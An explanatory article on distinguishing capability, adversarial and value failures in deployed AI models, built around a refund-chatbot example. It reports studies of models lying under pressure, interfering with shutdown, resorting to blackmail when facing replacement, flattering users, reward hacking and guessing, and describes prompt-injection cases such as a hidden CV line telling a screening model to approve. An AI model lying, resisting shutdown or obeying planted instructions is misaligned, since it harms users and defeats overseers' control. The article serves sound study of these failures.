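# Telling capability failures apart from adversarial and value failures in deployed AI models

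## What the three kinds of failure are

Deployed AI models sometimes cause harm, and these failures differ in their causes. In a capability failure, the model lacked the knowledge, skill or reliability that the task needed. In an adversarial failure, someone manipulated inputs, data or access to make the model go wrong. In a value failure, the model competently pursued something other than what its developers or users wanted. These failures are hard to tell apart because all three can produce exactly the same harmful output.

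Suppose an online shop forbids refunds on discounted coats. A customer who bought one asks for her money back, and the shop's chatbot promises a full refund within five days. The model may have lacked information about the rule and answered according to what most shops do. It may have had that information but followed a fake notice from head office, which the customer had pasted into the chat, telling it to approve every refund that day. Or it may have had the information and not been tricked, but the shop had trained it on customers' satisfaction ratings, and it learned to say yes because customers prefer that answer.

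Something close to this happened with Air Canada's chatbot, which cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that did not exist. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this under "hallucination", the usual word for information that a model makes up. That treats the error as a capability failure, which may well be right, but we can't establish that from the wording of the chatbot's promise.

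### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Each kind of failure has a counterfactual test, which considers what would have happened if one thing had been different. If more knowledge or skill would have stopped the chatbot from promising the refund, that points to a capability failure. If removing the attacker would have stopped it, that points to an adversarial failure, and if the right objective would have stopped it, that points to a value failure. Teaching the rule to the chatbot that lacked it prevents the promise, but doesn't change the chatbot that learned from ratings, because that model already had the rule. Extra skill might only make that model's promises more convincing.

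A sharp enough model would have recognised the fake notice from head office, so on a loose reading every successful attack is also a capability failure. We can separate the two by asking only about the skill the task itself needed, which here is answering ordinary customers correctly. Robustness is the ability to keep performance steady when inputs differ from those in training. A robustness failure can be of either kind, because the unfamiliar input may arise by chance or come from an attacker.

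The value question has a different weakness, which is that it assumes somebody can say what the right objective was. This is easy to decide after the damage is done. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that almost any harmful consequence can pass for "unintended" if nobody fixed the intention beforehand. An AI system may also cause harm by accident even if it does what its makers want, and may cause none even if it doesn't. Großmann's remedy comes from negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known at the time. For the shop, that means judging the chatbot by the refund policy in force that day, not by what the manager later wishes it had said.

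Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), distinguishes a mistake from a wrong objective by where the reason for the harm lies. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.) An intrinsic reason lies in the model or its training. Researchers could in principle detect it in the model's internal activity, even if the model can't put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in the model's surroundings. DeepMind's example is a system that tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral because nobody told it about the funeral. By this standard, a chatbot that makes a promise in reaction to a customer's mood has an intrinsic reason, while one that makes the promise because the shop changed its policy an hour ago has an extrinsic one. DeepMind also counts bias against minority loan applicants as misalignment,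 its word for value failure, though such bias could as easily be classed as poor skill.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message may produce a promise on one run and a refusal on the next. Each question should therefore be about how often the promise would have appeared, rather than whether it would have appeared at all.

### Two routes to a wrong objective

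A value failure requires competence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order it did not know at the start. During training, a second bot, the "expert", visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles well and kept following the bot, although it could observe that it was losing points. This was a value failure, because the agent was skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. It also did more harm than an incompetent agent would have. An agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, whereas this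 one got a heavily negative score.

The simplest source of a wrong objective is a misspecified objective, which is a training signal or instruction that rewards something other than the intended result. Satisfaction ratings are a misspecified objective for the refund chatbot because they measure how customers feel, not whether the answer was true. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without making them correct more often. A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes, including greater use of user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial alone. Reward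 hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture, also stems from misspecified objectives, and it was involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents.

A model can also go wrong when the training signal is right. Suppose the shop had rewarded only correct answers, but every customer who asked for a refund in the training conversations happened to be entitled to one. "Grant the refunds that the policy allows" and "grant the refunds that customers ask for" would earn the same scores, and the model might learn either. The difference would show only when a customer asked for a refund that the policy doesn't allow, such as one for the discounted coat. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one in new situations.

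The standard demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reported the first experiments on the effect. An agent in a video game earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues found a case closer to the chatbot. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten example dialogues in which the model asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but when given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

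So the "right objective" in the value question can fail in two places, what the shop wrote down and what the model learned from it. The line between them is not sharp. DeepMind treats an underspecified objective, one that several goals would satisfy, as a source of misgeneralisation, whereas *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts underspecification as a frequent cause of misspecification. That paper also notes that both faults can occur in one system, when developers state the goal imperfectly and the model then generalises badly from that statement.

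### Attack and misuse

Attacks and misuse both involve someone with bad intent, so people often confuse them. Misuse is harmful use of a model by its user, whether or not any safeguard is defeated. If a customer asks the shop's chatbot to draft a convincing fake receipt and it does, she has misused it, even though the model did the job she gave it and she didn't have to break anything. An attack is an effort to make the model fail. The customer with the fake notice from head office attacked the chatbot, because she got her refund only by making it do its work wrongly.

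The two overlap when a user defeats a safeguard to get harmful help. They differ most clearly when the user is the victim. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the model will read, such as a website or a database, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. For example, a blameless customer could ask the chatbot to look at a product page where a stranger has hidden such text.

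An attacker can contaminate training data long before any harm occurs, so the test of whether a failure would have happened without the attacker has to cover training as well. If a group of customers had agreed to give top ratings whenever the shop's chatbot promised a refund, and the chatbot had been trained on those ratings, the result would be both an adversarial failure and a value failure, because the attack would have worked by giving the model a wrong objective.

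### Operator failure

All three questions concern the model or an adversary, not the people who run the model. Suppose a staff member pasted last year's more generous refund policy into the chatbot's standing instructions. Nobody attacked the model, and it read the policy correctly and tried to apply it, but its promise was still wrong. This is an operator failure, a human or organisational fault in setting up, instructing or supervising a model. The question for this kind of failure is whether the harm would have occurred if those people had done their part properly.

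Operator failures are easily mistaken for capability failures. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed the brittleness of the car's vision system. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recounts that later investigations showed the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

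The typical faults with chatbots and agents are a bad instruction and too much access. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt (the text a developer puts in front of every conversation). Ezell and colleagues cite this case, and they list giving AI agents more tools than a task needs as a hazard. They borrow from aviation, where investigators sort causes into four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, the preconditions for an unsafe act, and the act itself, which is the only level about what the person at the controls did.

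People disagree about whether carelessness of this kind counts as an accident. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum post about risks to humanity's survival, one reader placed negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind researcher behind the sphere experiment, replied that the word "accident" already implies blame when applied to a product. He gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX incidents, which were accidents that people blame on Boeing.

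### Where the distinction came from

The distinction between capability and value goes back at least to April 2018, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a short essay that narrowed the word "alignment". *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples for someone, not knowing that they prefer oranges, is aligned but mistaken. Teaching the assistant about fruit preferences would make it more useful, but no more aligned.

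Christiano conceded that the definition was "extremely imprecise", in part because it was unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system. He thought it was a mistake to equate the motive with whatever the training optimised, since evolution optimised humans for reproduction, yet humans do not set out to maximise it. He found the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic. Suppose the refund chatbot has come to act as though the shop wants happy customers above all. Christiano's definition doesn't clearly settle whether the model is mistaken about the shop's wishes or is pursuing a different goal. Shah and colleagues later avoided the problem by defining goals through behaviour. On their account, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whatever goes on inside the model. For misgeneralisation, they also require that the model be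 capable of the intended task, meaning that a better prompt or a little extra training would get it to perform that task.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who came to the subject from policy, wrote in February 2019 that analysts routinely divided AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where people use it unethically. They objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes. Misuse suggests changing the malicious person's motives or access, and accidents suggest making the engineer more careful and competent. They added a third perspective, structure, for situations in which changing any one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

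In November 2019, Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) for engineers and lawyers. It lists eleven intentional failures, which an adversary causes, and six unintentional ones. The unintentional failures include reward hacking, along with noisy images and incomplete testing.

The schemes divide failures differently, as the refund chatbot example shows. The classification below is an interpretation, since none of the three works discusses such a case.

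| Why the chatbot promised the refund | Christiano | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Siva Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did not know the policy | Aligned but mistaken | Accident | Unintentional |
| A customer fed it crafted text | No category | Misuse | Intentional |
| It learned to please customers | Not aligned | Accident | Unintentional |
| Staff loaded an old policy | Aligned but misinformed | Accident, or structure if pressure to launch explains the slip | No clear place |

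Christiano distinguishes capability failures from value failures but has no category for attacks. Microsoft distinguishes attacks from all other failures, so it groups a model that cannot do its job with one that does the wrong job well. Combining the two distinctions gives three kinds of failure. Later catalogues use both distinctions. For example, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of risks from dozens of earlier classifications, has separate headings for AI that pursues its own goals, for lack of capability or robustness, and for attacks on AI systems.

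### Why causes combine

Real failures seldom fit under just one of these headings. DeepMind does not call its own risk areas a categorisation, because they overlap and do not cover everything, and it expects many concrete cases to be mixtures. Ezell and colleagues analyse one such case, in which a prompt injection makes an agent send a user's private information to a stranger. The causes include the malicious text on the web page and the developer's failure to screen what the agent reads. Screening the input and keeping the agent away from sites known to carry such text would both help, and different people are in a position to do each.

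The refund chatbot can fail in the same way. Say the customer's fake notice worked only because training on ratings had left the model prone to agreeing, and the shop lost money only because staff had let the chatbot issue refunds without approval. Removing the notice, the tendency to agree or the unsupervised access would have prevented the loss, so each was necessary. The facts cannot settle which one was "the" cause, and people will tend to answer according to their interests. The developer will point to the customer, and the customer to the shop. But the facts can show which causes were necessary, and this gives a list of things that somebody could change.

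Testing faults one at a time can miss the cause, a problem familiar from the philosophy and law of causation. Suppose the model did not know the policy and had also learned to please, and either fault alone would have led it to promise the refund. Correcting only its knowledge or only its objective would not prevent the promise, so an investigator who stopped there would conclude that neither fault caused it. The remedy is to test changes in combination and look for the smallest set that would have prevented the harm.

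Safety engineers have long drawn this as a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from the accident and marks at each branch whether the causes below it had to occur together or any one was enough. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports on a 2024 demonstration by Mylius that applies the method to AI incidents, using language models to propose causes from written reports, but it describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage.

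## Tests that separate inability from a wrong objective

Investigators can rerun an incident involving a language model. They can send the refund chatbot the customer's exact words a hundred times, or change only one line of its instructions and see whether it still makes the promise. Researchers trying to tell a capability failure from a value failure can therefore often test counterfactuals instead of arguing about them.

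### Running the same task many times

Repetition is the cheapest thing to try. A model that doesn't know an answer and guesses will often guess differently the next time, while a model with a wrong goal might be expected to go wrong in the same direction on every run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, built a measure on this intuition. They started from a standard result in statistics, which splits a model's average squared error into two parts:

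error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the mean squared distance of individual answers from that average. Dividing variance by total error gives a measure called error-incoherence, which ranges from 0 (the model makes the same error every time) to 1 (the errors have no common direction).

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its squared error is 16 and its incoherence is 0. A model that alternates between 6 and 14 is right on average, so its bias is 0, but each answer is 4 away from the average. Its variance is 16, its squared error is also 16, and its incoherence is 1. A benchmark that reports only the total error gives both models the same score. A model that alternates between 10 and 14 falls between these two cases. Its average is 12, so its squared bias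 is 4, its variance is 4 and its incoherence is one half.

Statisticians usually estimate the two parts of the error by training a model repeatedly. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and reran the task, generally at least 30 times per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran each set three times. These questions came from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The models also attempted software repairs from SWE-bench, where automated tests check the code, and answered a questionnaire on safety matters such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. Multiple-choice answers have no arithmetic average, so the researchers compared probability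 distributions over the options, but the error still splits into the same two parts.

The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. To check whether this was only because hard questions take longer, the researchers split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

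Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to fail in the way industrial accidents happen than by consistently pursuing a goal nobody gave it. That conclusion assumes that bias indicates a wrong objective, which it often doesn't. A model that always reads miles as kilometres will give the same wrong distance on every run, so its incoherence is 0 even though its objective is correct.

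Real models make consistent errors of this kind. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time. Language models take in text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly found one D. More skill fixed the error, which is characteristic of a capability failure, although the repetition alone would have suggested a wrong objective.

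Scattered answers can also come from a wrong objective. A refund chatbot that has learned to please customers might promise a refund on one run, a voucher on the next and a free coat on the third. An investigator will find high variance when scoring the exact promise, but a constant error when scoring whether the chatbot gave away anything the policy forbids. The measured variance therefore depends on what the investigator counts as the answer.

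Hägele and colleagues partly address this problem by splitting bias further, into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and the intended one. The second gap is a misspecified objective, but the first still includes both goal misgeneralisation and mistakes like those of the model that misreads miles. They believe their own tasks had little misspecification, but worry that where objectives are poor, it would come to account for most of the error as better models make fewer mistakes of other kinds. A wrong objective would matter most on the open-ended versions of the safety questions, but these had no agreed right answer, so they could report scatter but not bias.

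Other critics challenged both the paper's terminology and its inference. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), complained that the technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that the paper and its publicity switch between that definition and the everyday meaning. The complaint has some merit, because the paper sets its measurements beside a survey in which people ranked AI models, organisations and well-known humans by how coherent they seemed, and those people were presumably not thinking of variance divided by error. A second post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. A third, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the basic observation but argues that the single measure of incoherence combines at least three mechanisms, each with its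 own cause and fix.

The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR conference website has "incoherence" where the current text of the paper has "error-incoherence". The longer term is harder to confuse with the everyday word, but it doesn't address the other two objections.

Repetition is still useful because it shows whether averaging would help. When the team combined several o4-mini answers to each GPQA question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers combined, but bias didn't change. A shop could likewise test whether a vote among five runs would stop its chatbot's false promises. If the promises continue despite the vote, the shop knows that the fault is steady but not what it is, and has to change the conditions to find out.

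### Asking the same thing without the pressure

One test is to change what the model could gain from its answer. For example, someone could ask the refund chatbot, when no customer is waiting, whether the shop takes back discounted coats, which it doesn't. If the chatbot says yes, it probably has the policy wrong. If it says no and then promises the next customer a refund on a discounted coat, missing knowledge can't explain the promise.

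Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, ran this comparison on a large scale. Each of their 1,500 examples has a factual claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to state something false. The researchers gave the model the pressure prompt and recorded what it stated. They also asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agreed with one another, the researchers treated them as the model's belief. A second language model sorted the replies, and a program compared them.

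This produces separate scores for accuracy, which compares the model's belief with the truth, and honesty, which compares its statement with that belief. A model that reports a wrong poverty rate it believes is inaccurate but honest, and one that knows the rate and reports another is accurate but dishonest. Ren and colleagues point out that developers had often used tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, so a model could seem more honest because it had learned more facts.

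The test works only if the pressure doesn't change what the model believes. A prompt that begins "new evidence suggests" might change it, and then a false statement would no longer be a lie, so the researchers excluded such prompts. They also excluded matters of opinion and obvious fiction. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, the results matched their automatic sorting 86.4% of the time.

The paper tested 30 models from early 2025 or before. Among the ten whose rates it lists, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. When asked afterwards, models tended to acknowledge that they had lied. Across 27 models, more training compute correlated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty (−0.60). If ignorance caused the false statements under pressure, models trained with more compute should have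 made fewer of them.

The second correlation is probably less striking than it looks. The honesty score counts every example without a lie, including those where the model had no consistent belief to contradict. A model therefore gets credit for honesty when it is ignorant, and larger models lose some of that credit because they know more. The lie rate counts the remaining examples, so it has the same weakness. But ignorance can't explain the lies that were counted, since the researchers recorded a lie only where the model's neutral answers had agreed with one another. Ren and colleagues could also partly improve honesty with representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity directly. An adjustment towards honesty adds no facts, so if it stops some of the false statements, a lack of facts did not cause those statements.

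MASK can rule out ignorance as the cause of a false statement, but whether the lie is a value failure depends on whose wishes the model should have followed, because somebody usually asked for the lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later study that uses the benchmark, lists its six kinds of pressure prompt. In one, the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Another requests disinformation, and a third asks the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that complies is doing what the person in charge of the prompt wanted, which makes the lie look more like misuse or operator failure than like a goal of the model's own. But the developer may well have wanted the model to refuse, and by that standard the lie is a value failure.

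### Making the instructions clearer

Sometimes people want conflicting things from a model. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models interfered with their own shutdown. The models were partway through a series of maths problems when they were told that asking for the next problem would shut them down, so complying meant leaving the task unfinished. Palisade saw interference most often in o3, sometimes even after telling it in advance to allow the shutdown.

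Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the instructions were unclear. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), the team rebuilt the situation for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version of the instructions 1,000 times. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away.

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
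| Solve the problems, with no advance word of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The original instructions, but the shutdown comes only after the task is done | 100% |

The DeepMind team also tried the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, with about 500 runs for each, and again found no resistance. Palisade ran its own follow-up, varying the wording of the instructions and whether they appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. Clearer wording reduced resistance there too, but didn't eliminate it. Palisade's wording also worked less well than the DeepMind team's when the team tried it in its own setup.

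The two groups' rates are not directly comparable. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, whereas DeepMind counted any delay, so not all of the 93% of runs that failed the first version of DeepMind's test were attempts to stay switched on. The new wording that took DeepMind's result from 84% to 100% also made two changes at once. It put the shutdown first, and it told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because some runs had failed by doing nothing.

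Even so, both groups found that clearer instructions raised compliance. The DeepMind team concluded that the behaviour showed a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions and gave little evidence of a drive to survive. The last row of the table is the strongest support for this, because no model resisted after the maths problems were finished, when a model that wanted to survive for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist as before.

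The results are less informative about a model that puts its task ahead of an order to stop. One commenter on the post objected that a clear instruction may outweigh a model's reason for avoiding shutdown without removing it, leaving that reason in place for situations that no instruction covers. Another thought the advance warning was already clear enough, which would make it hard to blame the wording for the 16% of runs in which the model ignored it. The DeepMind team replied that it had varied the instructions to find out which factors mattered in this setup, not to offer a general remedy.

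Later experiments have not settled the dispute. A Google DeepMind team found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The team added that businesses almost never write such language into their prompts. But Song, a researcher whose team had tested whether models protect other models from shutdown, told Fortune that her prompts didn't contain such language either. Anthropic had earlier removed the goal altogether in a scenario where a company plans to replace its AI model, and most models still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the setup, but couldn't say how much each contributed.

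### Mixing useful instructions with irrelevant ones

*No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents handle a milder version of this conflict, in which material they need for a task also contains an unrelated instruction. The researchers studied terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer, and started from 89 existing tasks, such as repairing a damaged database. They removed some necessary information from the user's request and placed it in a file or other output that the agent would come across while working. Next to this cue they put a distractor, an instruction unrelated to the request. In the database task, the cue gave the number of records to recover, and the distractor was an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. Nothing in the setup was an attack, and following the distractor did not harm the main task.

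The researchers scored each agent on cue utilisation and distraction resistance. Cue utilisation is how often the agent finished the task after seeing the cue. They counted only tasks that the same agent could solve from the full original request, so that tasks beyond its ability wouldn't lower the rate. Solving a task proves ability, but a low score may reflect withheld effort rather than inability. Distraction resistance is how often the agent left the distractor alone after seeing it. Multiplying the two rates gives a "task alignment" score, which is high only if both rates are high.

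| Model | Tasks solved from the full request | Cue utilisation | Distraction resistance | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

Mavali and colleagues tested ten models and describe skill and task alignment as "only weakly coupled". Across those models, the rank correlation between the two is roughly zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were almost equally skilled, but one had three times the task alignment of the other. Qwen-3.6-35B solved fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5.5 but scored higher on alignment. In the typical failure, the agent used the cue and finished the job, but also did the irrelevant task introduced by the distractor.

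Telling a relevant instruction from an irrelevant one is a skill, so the agents' ability to do the task doesn't establish that this was a value failure. In its notes on the database task, GPT-5.5 treated the kernel file as one of the requirements, so it may have been aligned but mistaken, in Christiano's terms. Claude Opus 4.7 noted that the instruction had not come from the user and ignored it. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors that contained nothing specific to the task, but only 50% of those written to fit it. Removing the useful cue also made agents 9 to 19 percentage points less likely to follow the distractor. Both results suggest that the agents misjudge what belongs to the task rather than obey any instruction they see.

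A further experiment helps separate the explanations, although the researchers ran it to see whether any of six defences against prompt injection would remove the distractor's influence and keep the cue's. Most achieved one of these aims by sacrificing the other. With a filter called SIC, GPT-5.4 mini followed the distractor in 3% of runs instead of 65%, but it solved 1% of tasks instead of 36%, because the filter deleted the cue as well. With Task Shield, which has the model itself judge whether an instruction serves the user's goal, GPT-5.4 mini followed the distractor in 7% of runs and still solved 33% of tasks. Task Shield didn't produce this gain on MiniMax-M2.7 or Qwen-3.6-35B.

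Most likely, GPT-5.4 mini could tell a cue from a distractor when something made it check, but didn't check by default. The other two models may have been unable to tell them apart. If so, the same irrelevant errand was closer to a fault of disposition in GPT-5.4 mini and to a capability failure in the other two.

### Guessing, where the two causes meet

Hallucination normally counts as a capability failure, and in part it plainly is one. Kalai and colleagues trace the first part of the problem to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The model can learn spelling because it follows patterns and examples are everywhere, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only memorise them. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a pretrained model should hallucinate on such facts at a rate of at least about the share that appear exactly once in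 the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

But a model that lacks a fact can still decline to answer. When asked for one researcher's birthday "if you know", DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues blame this failure to decline on how developers grade their models.

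Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right. The expected score for guessing is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and the expected score for admitting ignorance is 0. Guessing wins whenever p is above zero, however slim the chance. Suppose that a wrong answer instead costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1 chosen by the examiner. The expected score for guessing becomes

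p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, the result is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points (the 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2) and 0.9 means 9. If a model is 60% sure of a birthday and errors carry no penalty, its expected score from guessing is 0.6 points. At a threshold of 0.75, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

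Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. Such grading can rank a model higher even when it makes more errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. By accuracy alone, o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini. It answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, whereas GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, though most of them encourage guessing.

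Grading by accuracy alone also discourages repairs. The Nature paper tested a simple one on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Repetition suits this purpose because inconsistent answers are a fair sign that the model doesn't know. All four models made fewer errors, but they also gave fewer right answers because some of the discarded guesses had been correct. A developer looking only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the repair.

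A confident false birthday can have two causes at once. The model lacks the date, and it may answer anyway because a misspecified objective rewarded guessing. The second diagnosis holds only if the model can recognize when it is guessing. To test this, an investigator can state the scoring rule in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, and then raise the penalty for wrong answers. If the model abstains more as the penalty rises, it can estimate its own uncertainty, which suggests that its earlier guesses came from the incentive. If the penalty makes no difference, the model may be unable to estimate its uncertainty, or it may have learned to answer so consistently that one sentence in the question doesn't change its behavior.

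Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, did something close to this with number puzzles that require combining three to eight given numbers to reach a target. By default, the models almost never refused a puzzle, however hard. The researchers then added an instruction encouraging the models to say when they couldn't solve a problem. With it, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 did refuse puzzles, which shows that they could refuse but normally didn't. The instruction had no effect on gpt-oss-120b.

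For Qwen3-32B, the team also compared each refusal with the model's ability, counting a puzzle as within its ability if the model solved it in more than half of its attempts. The model answered a puzzle beyond its ability (overconfidence) in 20% of cases and refused one it could solve (overcaution) in only 3.4%. On the hardest puzzles, it refused only about 30% of those it should have refused and about 10% of those it could have solved.

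Calling a model "overconfident" here assumes a penalty for errors. A cutoff of one half means setting t to 0.5, which makes the penalty for a mistake equal to the reward for a correct answer. If mistakes carried no penalty, a model with a 40% chance of success would be right to try.

Guan and colleagues then built that penalty into training. They gave models +1 for a correct solution, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, and turned failed attempts into examples of how to refuse. Wrong answers in place of refusals fell from 65.5% to 7.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 78.6% to 1.0% for Qwen3-14B, while the models solved the puzzles about as well as before. The training had changed what they did when they couldn't find a solution. Because it combined examples of refusing with the new rewards, the experiment can't show how much of the old behaviour came from the incentive and how much from never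 having learned to refuse.

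## Recognising a failure caused by an attacker

To show that someone attacked a model, an investigator has to trace the input that set off the failure, look for signs that a person crafted it for that purpose, and check whether the failure stops when the input is removed. For the refund chatbot, that input is the fake notice from head office that a customer pasted into the chat.

### Tracing, inspecting and removing the input

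The origin of a text narrows down who could have planted it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks written for NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes direct attacks from indirect ones. The person using the model carries out a direct attack, while a third party carries out an indirect one by planting text in something the model reads.

A chat transcript is enough to trace the fake notice to the customer. If the chatbot had read the notice on a product page, the page might have changed by the time anyone looked, so the shop would need a record of what the model read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every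 tool call. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep similar logs for investigators. They note that public incident databases usually lack an agent's written reasoning, which could help explain how an injection succeeded.

Text from outside isn't necessarily hostile. The customer might have pasted a genuine notice from last year, believing it still applied. Text is more likely to have been crafted as an attack if it addresses the model instead of a human reader, is hidden from human readers, or asks for something unrelated to the document's purpose. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it, which an honest applicant would have no reason to do.

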